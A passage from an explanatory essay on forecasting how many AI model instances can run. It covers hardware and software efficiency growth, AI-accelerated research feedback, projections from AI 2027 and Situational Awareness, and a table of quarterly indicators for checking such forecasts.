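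The rate is also hard to sustain for a given level of ability. In Epoch AI's price data, the decline slows to about fivefold a year two years after a model first reaches a given score. If hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, then with the same correction for cheaper chips, the number of instances would grow about 8-fold a year.

Forethought's newsletter summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* claims that AI could overtake all human researchers even if progress slowed to half its current rate, and that the combined research effort of AIs could then grow another millionfold within a decade. That would require fourfold growth each year, much less than 25-fold.

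Ten years is a long time for such growth to last, though. If hardware doubled every year for four years and then stopped growing, it would contribute a factor of 16. Software would have to improve about threefold every year for the decade to supply the rest. A trend in prices since 2022 can't show that this is possible.

According to a post announcing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a century's worth of technological progress could take a decade even if growth in computing power stopped soon and AI didn't speed up its own development. But this applies only once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, and Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work suggests it can't yet.

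### When instances do the research

The projections so far take the rate of software progress as given. In the feedback case, some instances do AI research and find ways to serve models with less compute. The same chips can then run more instances, which do more research.

In "II. From AGI to Superintelligence", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner expected that a leading laboratory could go from a few hundred researchers to more than 100,000 times as many. He thought this larger workforce could get 100,000 times as much out of the same computing power within a year. People would need ten years to achieve the same gain at the pace he described, about threefold a year.

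Software improvements can take effect much faster than new factories because a company only has to distribute the new version. A program that compresses the KV cache better can be running on every chip within days, whereas datacentres usually take more than a year to build and chip factories take several years. Better designs might shorten construction, but people still have to pour the concrete and connect the power.

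If AI makes research *s* times as fast, a company gets *s* years of ordinary software progress in each calendar year:

> yearly efficiency gain = (ordinary yearly gain)^s

If serving efficiency would ordinarily double each year, the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated for Anthropic would raise the yearly gain to 3.7-fold, and a fourfold speed-up would raise it to 16-fold. AI 2027 projects AI research running four times as fast in the first quarter of 2027, ten times in the second and 50 times in the third, so readers can soon check at least the first of these figures.

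Progress that speeds up may not keep accelerating. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and allows the company to run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research, it takes nine months, and progress accelerates. If it needs three times as much, it takes 18 months, and progress slows despite the extra researchers. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the extra researchers could add less if the work is hard to divide among them.

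Research also uses chips that could serve customers. In AI 2027, the leading company increases the share of its computing power used for experiments from 5% in 2025 to 35% in late 2027. The share that serves customers falls from 30% to 13%, although the computing power serving them still grows because the company has many more chips. In the formula, part of the gain in efficiency offsets the fall in the inference share.

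Faster research also doesn't necessarily produce more instances. Dean's forecast has the number of copies doubling during 2027, from 300,000 to 600,000, and their speed nearly doubling. Their total output grows 3.7-fold, and the hardware they run on grows 2.5-fold, so better software and smaller models account for only a factor of 1.5. Most of the benefit of the scenario's rapid research progress goes into making each copy more capable.

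### What to check each quarter

Each term in the formula has its own data, so a forecaster can find out which one is wrong.

| Input | What to check | Sign that the projection is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Epoch AI's chip sales data | Growth stays below 19% a quarter, which is twofold a year |
| Chips in operation | Datacentre openings | The lag between sale and operation exceeds two quarters |
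| Inference share | Developers' spending on research and inference | The share moves far from one half |
| Serving efficiency | Benchmarks of the same model over time | New chips stay well below their predicted throughput |
| Resources per agent | Context lengths and the cost of an agent-hour | Either doubles in less than a year |
| Use | Chip rents, token totals and companies' counts of their agents | Rents fall sharply while chip sales keep rising |

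Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* describes a data series on the share of their chips that the leading developers use for research, training and inference.

Chip sales are uneven, so one quarter is a poor guide to the trend. For example, Epoch AI found that TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026, which is far above the trend for all chips. Comparing four quarters with the previous four removes most of this unevenness.

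The figures being compared also have to cover the same dates. AI 2027's figure of 18 million for the end of 2025 looked too high against the world total that The Decoder reported in January 2026, but probably only because that total left out the last months of 2025.

If chip sales slow, the price of renting chips helps explain why. Rising rental prices would mean that customers want more chips than factories can make, so forecasters should lower their estimates of hardware growth but can still assume that chips stay busy. Falling rental prices would point to weak demand, so forecasters should lower their estimates of utilisation and, for later years, hardware growth.

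Resources per agent are the hardest input to track, because companies rarely publish how long their agents' contexts are or how much hardware they use. SemiAnalysis and Artificial Analysis have each recorded coding sessions, but the users and session lengths differ, so comparing the two doesn't show a trend. Researchers could measure the trend by giving each quarter's leading model the same set of real tasks and recording the memory and chip time it uses.
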